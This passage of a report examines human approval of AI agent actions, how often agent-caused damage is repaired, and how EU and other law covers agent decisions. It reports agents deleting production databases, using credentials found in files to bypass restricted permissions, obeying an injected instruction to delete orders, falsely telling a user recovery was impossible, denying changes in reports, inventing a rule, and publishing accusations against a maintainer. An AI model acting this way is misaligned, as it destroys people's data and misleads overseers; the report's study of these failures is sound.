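The missing experiment would use Anthropic's method to test people doing their real jobs. Developers, fraud analysts and office workers would agree in advance that a few of their approval prompts over several months would be fake. Only the text of these prompts would be changed, so nothing harmful could run. Some would describe plainly dangerous actions, and others would describe actions that went only slightly beyond the person's instructions. The fakes would need to be rare, perhaps 1 prompt in 500, so that people didn't start looking for them.

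Researchers would randomly vary how often the agent asks and what the prompt shows. They would also compare a person alone, a classifier alone, and a classifier that refers only uncertain cases to a person, counting refusals of harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Each group would need only about 200 people, each seeing one fake, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14% and 25%.

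The same method could settle whether it is better to ask people to confirm a plan or a single action. Researchers would show some people a harmful step within a plan and show others the same step in its own prompt. If more people caught the step in the plan, asking them to confirm plans would be better, regardless of what share of plans they rejected overall.

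## How often is the damage from agent failures repaired?

Reviewers miss many harmful actions and software misclassifies others, so agents will do some damage whatever safeguards an operator chooses. Nobody has measured how often that damage is repaired. The evidence consists of a few well-documented incidents, several collections of public reports, and one large experiment on databases, but it shows fairly clearly what recovery depends on.

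### Three databases that came back

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it should have changed nothing. Replit's checkpoints brought the data back, although the agent had told Lemkin this was impossible. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering the data. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the company has since had the agent search its documentation to give more accurate answers.

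In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the chain of small mistakes behind the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing everything it has created, but he had left that file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates, and copied the old file across. The agent loaded the file and then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. But the file listed the real servers, so the command deleted them, along with two and a half years of homework and projects and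 all the automatic snapshots.

Grigorev couldn't find a backup. He paid AWS for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible from his account. AWS restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when a login failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database and its backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the credential as long-lived and valid for the whole account. Rental businesses lost access to their bookings and customer records, according to Euronews's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire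 database in 9 seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* says the outage lasted 30 hours and the recovery came two days after the deletion.

Kaya and colleagues point out that in all three cases the data came back from a layer the agent couldn't reach. Replit's platform held the checkpoints, AWS the hidden snapshot, and Railway its own backups. Without these copies, Grigorev would have had no backup to restore, and PocketOS would have lost three months of reservations, which its founder had described as gone, according to Tech.co.

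That kind of rescue depends on the provider, and operators who rely on its internal copies have no promise that one exists or that anyone will look for it. Earlier in April 2026, a Railway customer had asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* for any internal copy of a volume deleted by mistake, and an employee had replied that the deletion was permanent. Later, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad was told that Railway could do nothing for a customer without backups. The customer objected that Railway had restored PocketOS from off-site "disaster backups" that it kept whether or not customers set up their own.

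### Losses that lasted

The most widely reported permanent loss of autumn 2026 probably wasn't caused by an agent, though a count of agent failures based on the first headlines would have included it. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed a story from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources said that a production company had given an agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a series weeks before its premiere. Others disputed the agent's role from the first day, as the headline of Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) suggests. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived,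 but the editors had to cut the series again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

Better-supported cases appear in the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition after a user asked it to clear the cache of a single project. The command skipped the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her Gmail inbox. She used her phone to send it repeated commands to stop, but had to run to her computer to shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

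In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Like the Antigravity user, he had asked for a minor chore and lost unrelated files. Unlike that user, he got them back. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered them through Dropbox, an online storage service that had another copy.

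### What users report about recovery tools

Hapuarachchi looked for public reports of people using recovery tools, because individual stories can't show how well the tools usually work. The study covered 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 platforms for running agents over long periods, and 12 research systems. Hapuarachchi set the search and grading rules in advance. Two language models then graded the evidence separately, further model runs settled the cases where their grades differed, and Hapuarachchi checked every final grade.

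For the harnesses and platforms, the search found 128 reports of a recovery tool in real use. The tool fully recovered the work in 19 of them, partly recovered it in 54, and failed in 45. The other 10 reports were unclear.

| What the user relied on | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Approving or interrupting the agent | 22 | 7 |
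| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks | 39 | 3 |

Checkpoints and rollback, which are meant to restore an earlier state, have the worst record. Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume a session, and others' sessions resumed without their settings. A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own work that they hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Undo in another agent, Kilo Code, reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

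Logs had the best results. None of the 25 reports describes a complete failure, because a saved record let people work out what had happened and fix it themselves. Approval had mixed results. Some users stopped an agent stuck in a loop, but one Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stalled installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders.

There were no public reports of compensating actions in use. None of the 38 harnesses and platforms offers them for effects on outside systems. Two can clean up when one of their own steps fails, but that doesn't help a customer whose order an agent has cancelled. Papers on six research systems describe compensation, and three report measurements of it, all on benchmarks. Hapuarachchi co-wrote the paper on one of the six, RAC, and so has an interest in the gap, but others can easily check that there are no public reports of such a tool in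 use.

### Why these reports give no failure rate

The 15% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often recovery works, because 98 of the 128 findings rest only on GitHub issues, which are public complaints and requests to a program's developers. People file issues when something breaks, but rarely to report that undo worked.

The true recovery rate depends heavily on how much more likely people are to report an incomplete recovery than a full one, which nobody knows. Not counting the unclear reports, there are 19 full recoveries and 99 partial or failed ones. If people are 10 times as likely to report an incomplete recovery, these numbers would fit a true recovery rate of about 66%. If they are 200 times as likely, the rate would be about 97%.

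The study also can't show how often recovery tools work, because Hapuarachchi recorded only the strongest evidence for each tool in each system. A checkpoint feature that has worked for thousands of people therefore counts once, the same as one that a single person tried and found broken. The figures are still useful to developers because they show that ordinary users run into failures in the two tools most often meant to restore their work.

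### An experiment with the same mistakes in different databases

An experiment avoids reporting bias because the researchers see every trial. Kaya and colleagues tested whether the damage from a mistake depends mostly on the model, the permissions or the database software. They built the same imaginary shop in several database systems and marked every 50th production record as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after the team tried the database's own recovery methods.

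The experiment had two layers. In the first, a script rather than an agent made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row, in four databases that store data in tables. The team repeated the mistakes under different permissions, with and without the minimum backup that each vendor recommends.

The second layer consisted of 9,468 trials with live agents in nine databases. The agents ran on six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the tasks contained a hidden hazard. For example, agents were told to free up disk space, clean up test data that was easy to confuse with production data, or summarise support notes, one of which contained an attacker's instruction to delete orders. The agents had either the access that a standard installation provides, usually an administrator's, or the restricted permissions described in the vendor's guidance.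 The team prepared no backups for this layer, so only a database's built-in protections could help.

The table gives results for six of the nine databases. Each percentage is a share of 432 trials.

| Database | Any protected records lost, standard access | Original records lost, standard access | Original records lost, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kafka | 11% | 3% | 0% |
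| PostgreSQL | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| MySQL | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| SQLite | about 15% | about 6% | Not tested, as it has no user accounts |
| Valkey | 13% | 11% | 0% |

Cassandra's agents were no more careful, destroying protected records in 62 of the 432 trials with standard access. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and these snapshots restored everything. The snapshots don't cover changes to individual rows, which explains the one permanent loss under restricted access.

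The team also had the advantage of attempting recovery within seconds. ClickHouse, another of the nine, keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, so an operator who discovered the deletion the next morning would be too late.

The first two columns of figures differ because many agents deleted only a backup. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under standard access, the only protected records lost were in a copy of the orders table, and the originals survived. In 154 of these trials, the task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. In the other 61, the agent deleted the copy to free up space. Losing a backup does no immediate harm, but it may make the next mistake permanent. Grigorev and PocketOS also had backups that the agent could delete along with the data.

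### What backups and restricted permissions prevented

In the scripted tests without backups, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database that the team could test caused a permanent loss of protected records, but none did with each vendor's minimum backup.

These were ideal conditions, however, because the team made the backup just before the mistake and nobody did any legitimate work in between. SQLite's backup is a copy of a file, so restoring one from last night would erase this morning's orders. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that the mistake had created remained after the restore, because the backup covered the shop's data but not the list of users. Accounts on these databases therefore need a separate check after a restore.

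Restricted permissions prevented losses when they blocked the kind of command that caused them. On Valkey, nearly all the lost originals came from commands that wipe a whole database, and on Kafka most came from deleting records or whole streams of them. The restricted accounts couldn't perform any of these operations, and the losses disappeared.

On PostgreSQL, 21 trials with standard access and 21 with restricted access lost original records. The restricted account couldn't delete a table, but it could still delete rows. About half of the PostgreSQL losses under standard access came from agents that obeyed the attacker's instruction in the support note and deleted the cancelled orders. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, restricted permissions helped mainly by protecting the backup copy.

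The scripted tests show the same limits. Restricted permissions stopped all 12 deletions of tables and similar objects, but only 3 of 12 mass deletions of rows and none of 6 mass updates. A filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands did better on updates, though the team had written the filter and the test mistakes in the same week. Neither protection stopped a clean-up command meant for test data from running on production data, because every part of the command was permitted and only its target was wrong.

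Some agents also got around the restrictions. The team had left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables, and it appeared in an agent's results in 106 of the 4,032 trials with restricted access. The agent used it in 24 of these, usually after the database had blocked a change that the task required. Two of those 24 trials ended in a permanent loss. PocketOS's agent similarly used the credential it found.

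### Knowing what to restore

A backup is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is missing. The agents in the experiment caused damage in 739 trials, and in at least 149 of these (20%) they left no usable account of it. In 122 trials the agent ran out of turns before writing a report, and in one more it stopped because of an error. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues reread only the reports that their software had flagged, so the real number may be higher. They recommend comparing the database before and after the task instead of trusting the agent's report.

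None of these percentages is a rate for agents in ordinary use, because the team designed most of the tasks to tempt an agent into a mistake and tested models far weaker than the best commercial ones. Under standard access, the share of trials with a permanent loss varied about as much between models, from 3% to almost 17%, as it did between databases. The figure for MySQL may also be too high, because the team cleared a log of changes that a real server would normally keep and could use to rebuild its data. The team has a possible conflict of interest because it makes a database tool, but it registered its plan in advance and published all its records. The results are most reliable as evidence about three safeguards: a snapshot before deletion, a backup the agent can't reach, and a ban on commands that wipe everything.

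### What incident catalogues record

A catalogue of real incidents might show how often damage is repaired. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a quotation from a source. The records distinguish cases in which an agent acted from those in which someone attacked it or a person acted on its output. They also show how each event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

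In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt. The 24% therefore depends on what kinds of cases each source publishes. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

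Harm recorded in this registry may have been repaired later. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit deletion as real data loss, even though Lemkin got his data back. The registry has a field for reversibility, but they left it out of their analysis because the sources rarely contain enough information. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources also don't cover whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, though they warn readers against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

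The AI Incident Database, an older public catalogue, has an entry for DataTalks.Club that lists the date, the companies involved and the number of news reports. The fact that AWS restored the snapshot appears only in the written description. To count the incidents in which damage was repaired, a researcher would have to read every entry and then look for follow-up reports, since the first article often appears before the recovery is over.

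Wang and colleagues come closest to a count. They found "no effective repair" in 42 of their 695 incidents (6%), and in 20 of the 42 the agent was working largely on its own. The label applies only where a source describes a repair that failed or wasn't possible, so the other 94% may include unrepaired incidents whose sources never mention repair. Cyera, a data security company, has also collected 188 cases, but as a vendor's compilation they are useful for finding examples, not for estimating a rate.

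### Files, databases, money, messages and secrets

The incidents and the experiment do support some conclusions about which kinds of damage people can repair.

| Damage | Chance of repair | What it mostly depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | Good if another copy exists, otherwise poor | Whether something copied the files elsewhere before the deletion | A few incidents and many user complaints |
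| Deleted databases | Good with a recent backup outside the agent's reach | Who can delete the backup, and how old it is | Three detailed incidents and a large experiment |
| Money sent | Varies widely | Whether the recipient or a payment company will return it | Single cases |
| Messages and posts | Partial at best | Who read them and what they did next | Single cases |
| Disclosed information | Poor, except for passwords and keys | Whether the owner can make the information useless | Single cases |

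How easily a payment can be reversed depends heavily on the payment method. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A shop can refund a purchase like that. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and queued instructions that moved 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $106,200. Nobody noticed until the ether had left the wallet, and no bank could cancel the transfer. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a product for rewinding agents' changes, told IT Brew that even ordinary bank transfers are harder to undo than changes inside a company's own systems.

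Agents can also spend money by using people's time. An Australian telecoms company's agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The company could call the technicians back, but it had already paid for the trips.

An agent's messages cause damage by influencing the people who read them. Cursor's support agent told customers that a login fault was due to a rule that didn't exist. Some complained publicly, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A company can correct a false statement within hours, but the correction doesn't bring those customers back. Damage to someone's reputation is even harder to repair. In one case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

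Disclosure is the hardest damage to repair. In one case, someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the company's log recorded the export only after the data had gone. Passwords and access keys are a partial exception because their owner can replace them, unlike a customer's date of birth. In one incident in Kumar and colleagues' registry, researchers found 11,908 exposed credentials that still worked, and the companies affected cancelled or replaced keys. This stops further use of a key but doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it.

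### Data that would give a true rate

Measuring the true recovery rate requires a count of all damaging failures, including those that someone fixed in a minute and never mentioned. Public reports can't supply this count, but the companies that run agents could. They could randomly sample sessions from users who consent and compare the state of files, databases and accounts before and after each one. Researchers would then ask the user whether any of the changes were mistakes. This would also catch damage that nobody had noticed.

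For each failure, the record should include:

- what the agent damaged, and who bore the loss
- when someone noticed, and how
- whether a copy or a compensating action was available
- who carried out the repair, from what, and how long it took
- what was still missing or wrong after a day, a week and three months

Researchers could estimate a recovery rate to within 5 percentage points from about 400 failures. If one session in 1,000 causes damage, they would have to search about 400,000 sessions to find that many. To estimate separate rates for files, databases, money, messages and disclosures, they would need about 400 failures of each kind. Disclosures may be so rare that researchers would have to look specifically for sessions in which an agent sent data outside the company.

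Cloud providers such as AWS and Railway could help sooner by publishing how many customers ask them to restore data after an agent has deleted it, how often they succeed, and how often they find a copy the customer couldn't see. These figures would leave out customers who recovered the data themselves or never asked for help, but they would show whether PocketOS's recovery was typical. Operators can also run their own tests. Since the deletion, Grigorev has had a program restore the latest backup every night and check that the database can be read. This shows whether a restore would work, but not whether anyone would notice the damage in time.

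A single percentage could still mislead, because failures differ in size. Suppose agents delete 95 files worth $100 each and cause 5 leaks that cost $100,000 each. If someone restores every file but nobody can repair the leaks, the recovery rate is 95% by number of failures but only about 2% by value.

The repair rate would also depend on whom the researchers ask. PocketOS could describe its database as recovered, but a rental business that went without its bookings during the 30-hour outage might have turned customers away, and restoring the database did not recover that lost business.

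## Does the law on automated decisions cover what agents do?

Many of the actions agents take fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the main European rule on automated decisions. The law on automated decisions might help the innocent seller who lost an income when the marketplace's agent suspended them. It does almost nothing for the car rental businesses that lost their bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, because that agent wasn't making a decision about anyone.

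### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The duty to respect this right falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. For an agent, that is usually the operator. A case has to meet four conditions:

1. **It concerns a human being.** The GDPR protects people, not companies. A seller who trades under their own name is covered, but a limited company is not.
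2. **Someone or something has made a decision about that person.** Courts read "decision" broadly, and it can include a calculated score.
3. **No human was meaningfully involved.** Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result doesn't count.
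4. **The effect is legal or similarly significant.** Ending a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The fourth condition is the vaguest. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, repeats three signs from the earlier guidelines that a decision has a significant effect: it may significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, it may affect them for a long time or permanently, or, in the most extreme cases, it may exclude or discriminate against them.

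A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

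Article 22 bans some automated decisions and gives people a way to challenge most of those it allows. But it doesn't require the controller to wait before acting or to be able to undo what it has done.

### When a score is already a decision

Agents often act on results from other companies' software, so it can be unclear who made a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this question in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a woman's ability to repay, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

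The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court's main reason was that people could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA could refuse to give one because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

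The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. So a marketplace can't defend a prohibited decision by pointing out that the seller never objected.

### What the controller has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her.

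The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to Stewart's proposal to let people test a decision by changing its inputs.

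The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, since people can't argue against a decision they don't understand. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret can't simply refuse to give it, but has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

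The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy when an agent makes the decision. A credit agency can describe the formula it used, but an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so the marketplace would need saved records and repeated tests to work out how the agent decided.

### Drivers and the "symbolic" reviewer

The rulings closest to the marketplace example concern Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Several drivers sued in the Netherlands, where both companies had their European base. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that employees on a risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

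In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not made clear their qualifications and knowledge. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and in a related case it ordered Ola to disclose how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

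The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company. A marketplace that wants to keep its suspensions outside Article 22 has to be able to show who reviewed them, what that person knew, what they looked at and whether they could reject a suspension. A record that somebody clicked "approve" won't be enough. If one analyst approves 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day, each review takes an average of 72 seconds at most, and a court might well doubt that the analyst considered all the relevant data.

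The legal test doesn't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If a qualified analyst reads every file but misses most errors, the review probably still counts as meaningful involvement. The decision would then fall outside Article 22, and the seller would have no right under that article to contest it.

### The innocent seller

Assume the seller is a sole trader who depends on the marketplace for most of their income. The agent's actions then fare differently.

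| Action | Does Article 22 apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | Very probably | It cuts off the seller's income, and no employee was involved |
| Holding the 4,000-euro payout | Depends on how long | A day's delay is minor, but three weeks could leave the seller unable to pay rent |
| Cancelling the twelve orders | For the seller, as part of the suspension. For most buyers, no | A buyer who gets a refund for a lamp has suffered an inconvenience |
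| Emailing the buyers | Probably not by itself | It discloses information about the seller but decides nothing further |
| Reporting the seller to the fraud list | Yes, if other marketplaces rely heavily on the list | The report then works like SCHUFA's score |

This assumes that each tool call is a separate decision. The seller could argue instead that the agent made only one decision, when it found the account fraudulent, and that its later actions carried out that decision. On that view, a successful challenge would cover the emails and the report as well as the suspension. The argument fits the facts, since all the actions followed from one finding, but the Court of Justice's rulings so far concern credit scores rather than agents.

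If Article 22 applies, the marketplace needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because a seller who has to agree to trade isn't consenting freely. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read it, mention fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise, but the marketplace would still need a law that permits its decision.

The remaining ground is the contract, which applies only if automatic suspension is *necessary* for it. In the earlier example, the agent suspends 10,000 sellers a year. If an analyst needed 15 minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. A marketplace of that size could hardly call this impossible. A short hold on the payout would prevent a fraudster from taking the money before an analyst starts work. The marketplace would therefore have a much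 stronger legal position, and the agent would make fewer lasting mistakes, if the agent held payouts overnight and left suspensions to an analyst in the morning.

Sellers, unless they are limited companies, also have GDPR rights that don't depend on Article 22. They can have inaccurate data corrected, and they can generally have its use restricted while the marketplace checks its accuracy. The marketplace must also pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For the fraud report, these rights may help more than the right to contest, because a correction would also go to the three marketplaces that read the report.

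### A deleted database, a wrong booking and a chain of agents

PocketOS's agent deleted the booking records of the rental businesses' customers. Article 22 doesn't apply, however serious the harm, because the agent had not evaluated any of those customers or decided what they should get.

Other parts of the GDPR come closer than Article 22 to requiring a way to undo an agent's actions, but they cover only personal data, not a company's designs or source code. Companies that handle personal data must take security measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore access to the data promptly after a technical incident. Accidental loss of personal data is a breach, which the controller must report to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. People who suffer damage from a violation of the GDPR can claim compensation.

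Article 22 is even less likely to cover an agent that books for its own user. Suppose someone asks an agent for a flight to Porto in May and it buys a 300-euro ticket for June. The user chose to delegate the purchase, and the agent's decision was about a product, not a person. The loss is also unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who use data for purely personal purposes, and the AEPD guide doesn't cover domestic use. The user's best hope is the airline's cancellation terms or consumer law. If the airline's own agent rejects the booking because it has flagged the passenger as a fraudster, however, that could be a decision about a person, and Article 22 might apply if the consequences are serious.

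Article 22 is hardest to apply to chains of agents. In the earlier example, a scoring company rates the seller, the first marketplace reports the seller to the fraud list, and a second marketplace closes the seller's account. The second marketplace has made a decision under Article 22. Whether the scoring company and the first marketplace have each made one too depends on how strongly the next company in the chain relied on its output.

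The Court set no percentage. If the second marketplace closes 95 of every 100 accounts on the list, the report looks like SCHUFA's score. If it closes 30 after its own investigation, the report is one piece of evidence among several. The seller can't see these figures and may not know which company to ask. The scoring company may not know the figures either if its customers don't report what they do with its scores.

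In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the legal and computing scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale warned of such problems before agents were common. They pointed out that it can be unclear which step in a series is the decision, and that an early automated step can rule out options before any human sees the case. A company might also have employees review most cases while software alone handles a few. They doubted that courts could produce clear and consistent rules for many realistic systems. *SCHUFA* has since settled one important version of the problem, but only where a company relies strongly on a score it receives from another.

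The law also has a gap for small decisions that add up. If an agent lowers a seller's search ranking score by 1% every day, no single change is significant, but after 60 days the score has fallen by about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45). A court could treat the series as one decision, but the seller would first have to notice it.

### How data protection authorities read agents

Spain's AEPD and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) both hold the operator responsible for what an agent does, so an operator can't answer a complaint by saying that the agent did it. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other system a controller chooses. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI, rejects treating agents as legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

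The AEPD explicitly distinguishes Article 22 decisions from "other automated actions". For example, an agent that sends information by email or file transfer can breach confidentiality without making a decision about anyone. The AEPD tells controllers to manage the risk of these other actions and, in particular, to design certain actions to be reversible from the start. It also lists high-impact or irreversible actions as a threat separate from violations of Article 22.

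The AEPD guide also includes a preventive rule, adapted from the "Rule of 2" in browser security. Under this rule, an agent should not combine three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive information and acting automatically. An agent that reads incoming email, can search a user's private files and replies without supervision has all three, so it breaks the rule. Requiring a person to approve each reply would stop it acting automatically.

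The ICO concentrates more on decisions. It tells organisations that use agents to make decisions about people to consider how the decisions affect those people, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest a decision and how a human can meaningfully intervene. It also doubts that this will stay practical, because organisations may be unable to monitor a growing number of agents and may need to rely on "supervisor agents", and because the number of steps agents take could leave humans less opportunity to correct them. Since a supervisor agent isn't human, its approval doesn't make a decision any less automated, even though it may well catch more errors than a tired employee.

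The AEPD's approach fits agents better, because most of the damage in the incidents described earlier came from actions rather than decisions. But its guide is advice on complying with general duties. Someone harmed by an email can complain that the controller managed its risks badly, but proving that is harder than proving that no human reviewed a suspension. The ICO has promised more detail on agents in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

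### Other laws that give review or reversal

Several other laws give people a review, an explanation or a human decision-maker. Most apply to particular kinds of work or system.

| Law | What it provides | Status in December 2026 | Does it help the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it and stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit | No |
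| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a significant decision | In force on paper since August 2026, with doubtful effect until December 2027 | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human must decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can have the decision reviewed | Countries had to adopt it by 2 December 2026 | No, but it would help a delivery rider |
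| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | In force since February 2026 | Yes, for a sole trader under UK law |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | Reasons, and a new evaluation if the data was wrong | In force since July 2025 | No |
| EU platform-to-business regulation | Reasons for a suspension, and a complaints process | In force, with partial repeal under discussion | Yes, including a limited company |

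Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, mostly those in a list of sensitive uses. It requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interrupt it, and disregard or reverse its output, although reversing an output doesn't necessarily undo its effects.

Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. If a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a high-risk system's assessment, the customer can ask what role the system played, even if Article 22 doesn't apply. But the customer gets only an explanation, not a second decision.

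The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the changes approved in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) postponed them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those delayed. Anyone relying on it before December 2027 can therefore expect an argument about whether it has any effect yet. Neither article helps the seller anyway. The list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud.

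The Platform Work Directive is the strictest of these laws. It applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, so offering a review afterwards isn't enough. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of decisions that software merely supported. If a decision violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation. The directive works through national laws, and a worker in a country that has missed the deadline for adopting them generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

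The UK moved the other way when its 2025 Act lifted the general ban. A company may now make significant automated decisions on most ordinary legal grounds if it provides the safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement. Under these rules, a UK marketplace no longer has to prove that automatic suspensions are necessary for its contract with a seller, but it must still tell the seller about a suspension and provide a way to contest it.

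Minnesota's law sets out more clearly than the European rules what people can do when a company uses profiling for a significant decision, such as refusing them a loan or housing. They can question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different one. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. But the law doesn't protect people when they are trading or working.

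The seller's most useful protection may be the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which is not specific to AI and applies whether a person or an agent suspends a business. The marketplace must give reasons by the time the suspension takes effect, and let the business clarify the facts through the marketplace's complaints process. If the marketplace then reverses the suspension, it must reinstate the business without undue delay.

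### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions and then lists exceptions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission would replace this with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. The three permitted situations would stay, as would human intervention and the right to contest a decision.

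The larger change would allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. For the marketplace, this would weaken the argument about the two analysts, because employees' ability to review every suspension would no longer show that automation was unnecessary.

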